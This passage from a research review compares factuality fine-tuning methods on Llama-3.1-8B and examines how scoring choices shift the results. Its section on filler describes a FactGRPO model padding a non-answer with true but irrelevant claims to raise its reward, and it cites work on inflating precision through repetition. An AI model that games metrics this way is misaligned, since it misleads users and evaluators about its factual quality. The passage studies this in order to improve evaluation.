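For the shared test, Amatya and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each method, including the method's own SFT stage if it had one. They trained only LoRA adapters, which are small matrices. GPT-4o graded the answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and all 817 TruthfulQA questions as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the other two figures.

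| Training | SimpleQA: correct | Wrong | Declined | TruthfulQA: correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 15.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 47.6% | 10.8% |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 11.7% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 15.5% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 45.4% | 11.1% |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 14.6% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 47.3% | 12.4% |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 53.4% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 40.1% | 36.8% |
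| FAITH | 4.9% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 80.1% | 2.9% |

No method increased the share of correct answers by a statistically significant amount. For FLAME, FactAlign and KnowRL, that share stayed within two points of the untrained model's on both tests. FLAME reduced errors on SimpleQA by 3.7 points because it declined to answer more often.

FactGRPO raised correct answers on SimpleQA by 1.8 points, but it also raised wrong answers by 38 points. The model attempted about 400 more questions and got about 18 more right. This would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer did less than about a twentieth as much harm as a correct answer does good. The extra correct answers probably came from more guessing rather than new knowledge.

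On TruthfulQA, by contrast, correct answers fell by 18.5 points after FactGRPO training and wrong answers by 7.5, because the grader marked many more responses as not attempted. If none of the responses marked as not attempted asserted anything false, the trained model would be truthful on 60% of the questions and the untrained one on 52%. The loss in accuracy is thus partly a trade-off between factuality and truthfulness. The trade-off is a poor one unless a wrong answer does at least about two and a half times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

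A change in answer format probably explains both results. FactGRPO's training questions all require long factual answers, and the model learned to write that way everywhere. Its SimpleQA answers were almost five times as long as the untrained model's. Its SFT stage uses the responses with the highest precision, and a plain refusal contains no claims to score, so refusals were probably rare in the training data. On TruthfulQA, a long reply may discuss a topic without clearly rejecting the misconception, and the grader could then mark it as not attempted.

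Almost all of this drop in accuracy occurred during SFT. After that stage, FactGRPO's model scored 5.4% on SimpleQA and 23.6% on TruthfulQA, and FAITH's scored 4.6% and 16.5%. The later stages changed accuracy by at most 0.7 points for any method.

FAITH's losses also come from format. Its SFT data contain only short reference answers, and the average biography dropped from 274 words to 3 after SFT. A one-word answer can be right on SimpleQA but can seldom explain why a popular belief is false. FAITH's model scored 17.0% on TruthfulQA with the knowledge state in the prompt and 19.3% without it.

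### Long answers and irrelevant true claims

The long-answer tests were biographies and Alpaca-Fact, a set of 253 fact-seeking instructions from AlpacaEval. Amatya and colleagues scored the answers with VeriScore, using web search results as evidence, then used a language model to remove claims unrelated to the prompt. The table gives the results for 490 biographies, with *K* set to 20. The last two columns count only relevant claims.

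| Training | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims | F1, relevant claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 32.5% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 32.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 32.6% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 28.1% | 23.7% | 29.1% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 34.2% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2% | 3.6% |

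FAITH has the highest precision because its answers contain almost nothing. KnowRL made the biographies longer and less accurate. Its SFT stage had already lowered precision to 27.0%, and its reward could do little to correct this. The model never wrote the required tags on open-ended prompts, so the format reward was the same for every response. The factuality reward depended on looking up Wikipedia pages by title, but these prompts have no titles.

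FactGRPO's F1 is 1.7 points higher than the untrained model's, a small but statistically significant gain. The FactGRPO model made fewer supported claims on average, but F1 doesn't count supported claims beyond the twentieth in each biography, so a model can raise its score by spreading its supported claims more evenly across biographies.

Amatya and colleagues found true but irrelevant claims, which they call filler, in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one FactGRPO model said it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the first term of the reward. A plain refusal would have scored 0 because it contains no supported claims.

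This shows that the reward can encourage filler, but not that training taught the model to write it. For every method with long answers, between 36 and 46% of the biographies contained filler, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. Removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision by 4.1 points, compared with 6.8 for the untrained model. On Alpaca-Fact, however, FactGRPO lost more than the untrained model, 15.3 points compared with 12.7. The Suarez example also comes from a first run that left out the relevance term, though adding the term made no measurable difference in these short runs. The drop in win rate that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues measured after full training is better evidence of learned filler.

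Later rewards are designed to reduce filler directly. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) describes a reward that requires each part of an answer to be necessary and correct, and reports that it balances coverage and overall quality better than other checklist-based rewards. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts, drawn up before training, with a penalty for excessive length.

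### How relevance and repetition change the scores

Relevance filtering lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on Alpaca-Fact for the models with long answers. On biographies, FactGRPO was 0.9 points behind the untrained model before filtering and 1.8 points ahead after it.

Repeated claims can also raise the score. In one biography, VeriScore twice counted the statement that a woman was a community leader. *Core* (2024) had already shown that a model can inflate factual precision by repeating its highest-confidence claims or by making vague statements that are almost bound to be true. The effect of repetition is often small. In *DnDScore* (2024), removing duplicates changed FActScore by less than 2 points for most ways of splitting the text, and by almost 4 points for one.

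The number of claims the scoring program extracts from a response varies between runs. When Amatya and colleagues scored the same responses twice, the program returned an identical list of claims for fewer than half of them. Precision also depends on how responses without claims are treated. On Alpaca-Fact, FAITH's precision was 10.1% when these responses counted as zero and 78.1% when they were excluded.

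### The evidence source and the recall target

Amatya and colleagues next checked the biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, using the same program to judge them. The untrained model's precision fell 21 points, from 35.1 to 14.0%, while the most and least precise of the five models with long answers were 7 points apart when the evidence came from the web. KnowRL lowered precision under both sources. But if one paper had scored the untrained model against Wikipedia and another had scored KnowRL's model against the web, KnowRL would seem to have doubled precision, from 14 to 28%.

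Wikipedia supported only about two fifths of the claims that the web supported, so many of the claims it did not support were probably true. Checking against the web instead affected the models unequally, moving FLAME and FactGRPO from slightly below the untrained model to above it. FactGRPO's lead over the untrained model was statistically significant.

The recall target *K* has a similar effect on F1. Suppose a response has 10 supported claims out of 20, so its precision is 50%. If *K* is 10, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 67%, but if *K* is 20, both are 50%. *VERISCORE* (2024), which introduced the score, sets *K* to the median number of claims per response across all the models being compared. Adding a model that makes many claims per response can therefore lower every other model's score.

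The untrained model's F1 on the same biographies depended on which group of models set the target *K*, falling from 44.2% when *K* was 5 to 33.1% when it was 29. At a target of 20, the models with long answers scored within 5 points of each other. FactGRPO had one significant gain at that target, but it was no longer significant after Amatya and colleagues added the method's latest run to the group, which raised the median, and so the target, from 20 to 23.

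Papers that report VeriScore also differ in how they compute it. Luo and colleagues used GPT-5 as the underlying model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used the smaller models released with the original score, and reported the number of supported claims instead of recall because they considered *K* too arbitrary. They measured a precision of 25.9% for the untrained Llama on 183 biographies, while Amatya and colleagues measured 35.1% for the same model on 490. The two sets of biographies covered different people and were scored differently, which together produced a gap larger than most of the gains in the shared test.

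### Judges and human checks

The choice of judge affects how short answers are graded. When the open model gpt-oss-120b replaced GPT-4o as the judge, up to a third of the TruthfulQA grades changed. The untrained model's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 46.6%, and FactAlign's lead over it shrank from 1.9 points to 0.3. FactGRPO and FAITH still showed large losses, of 17 and 28 points. SimpleQA scores moved by less than half a point, probably because its reference answers are short and leave less room for judgement.

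Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims from the long answers without seeing the automatic labels. They agreed 78% of the time on whether web evidence supported a claim, so some of these decisions are difficult even for people. Both judged that 24 of the items were not claims.

Where the two agreed, VeriScore matched them on 84% of the claims, and most of its errors were rejections of supported claims. They confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. If these rates applied to the untrained model's biographies, about 17 of its 28 claims would be supported instead of 12. This estimate is rough because the sample did not reflect the normal mix of claims and the rates leave out claims on which the two disagreed. The pattern of errors suggests that the precision figures are too low for all the models.

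The relevance labels had a similar bias. The researchers agreed with 99% of the language model's decisions to keep a claim as relevant, but only 55% of its decisions to remove one. Filler therefore probably adds less to precision than the 4 to 15 points that the filter took away.

### What a small test can establish

The shared test used one 8-billion-parameter model, small adapters, English data and a single training run per method. Without repeated runs, differences of one or two points could be partly or wholly due to chance in training, so the ranking of FLAME, FactAlign and the untrained model is uncertain.

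The short training matters most for FactGRPO. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues reported that precision rose by 21 points on biographies and by 23 points on average over six test sets. The shared test detected a change of 1.7 points in F1 on biographies, so it would easily have detected a gain of 21 points. But a failure to reach that gain in 400 steps is weak evidence about the result after 3,700. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues tested with different models from those they had trained against, which makes their result more credible, but they had no human checks and did not filter out irrelevant claims.

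The adapters are a less likely explanation for the missing gain. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), a review of such methods, cites evidence that even very small adapters can match full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning. Adapters sometimes do worse in supervised training. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) cites a comparison in which they trailed full fine-tuning by 0.7 to 1.9 points on tasks with more than 1,000 examples, which is far less than 20 points.

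The shared test didn't evaluate FLAME as its designers intended, because it reused answers written by Llama-2-70B instead of the model's own.

Amatya and colleagues conclude that it matters little whether a method trains on responses the model writes during training, as KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH do, or on responses collected beforehand, as FLAME and FactAlign do. The evidence for this is weak because the stages they compared hardly changed the models, and a longer run might have produced a difference.

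Other findings do not depend on the training budget. KnowRL's released model gave fewer correct answers than its starting model, regardless of the new runs. FAITH's one-word answers appeared after an SFT stage of the length its paper specifies, and the drop on TruthfulQA was too large for a change of judge to explain. The effects of the evidence source, the recall target and the relevance filter come from scoring the same responses in different ways, so longer training would not remove them.
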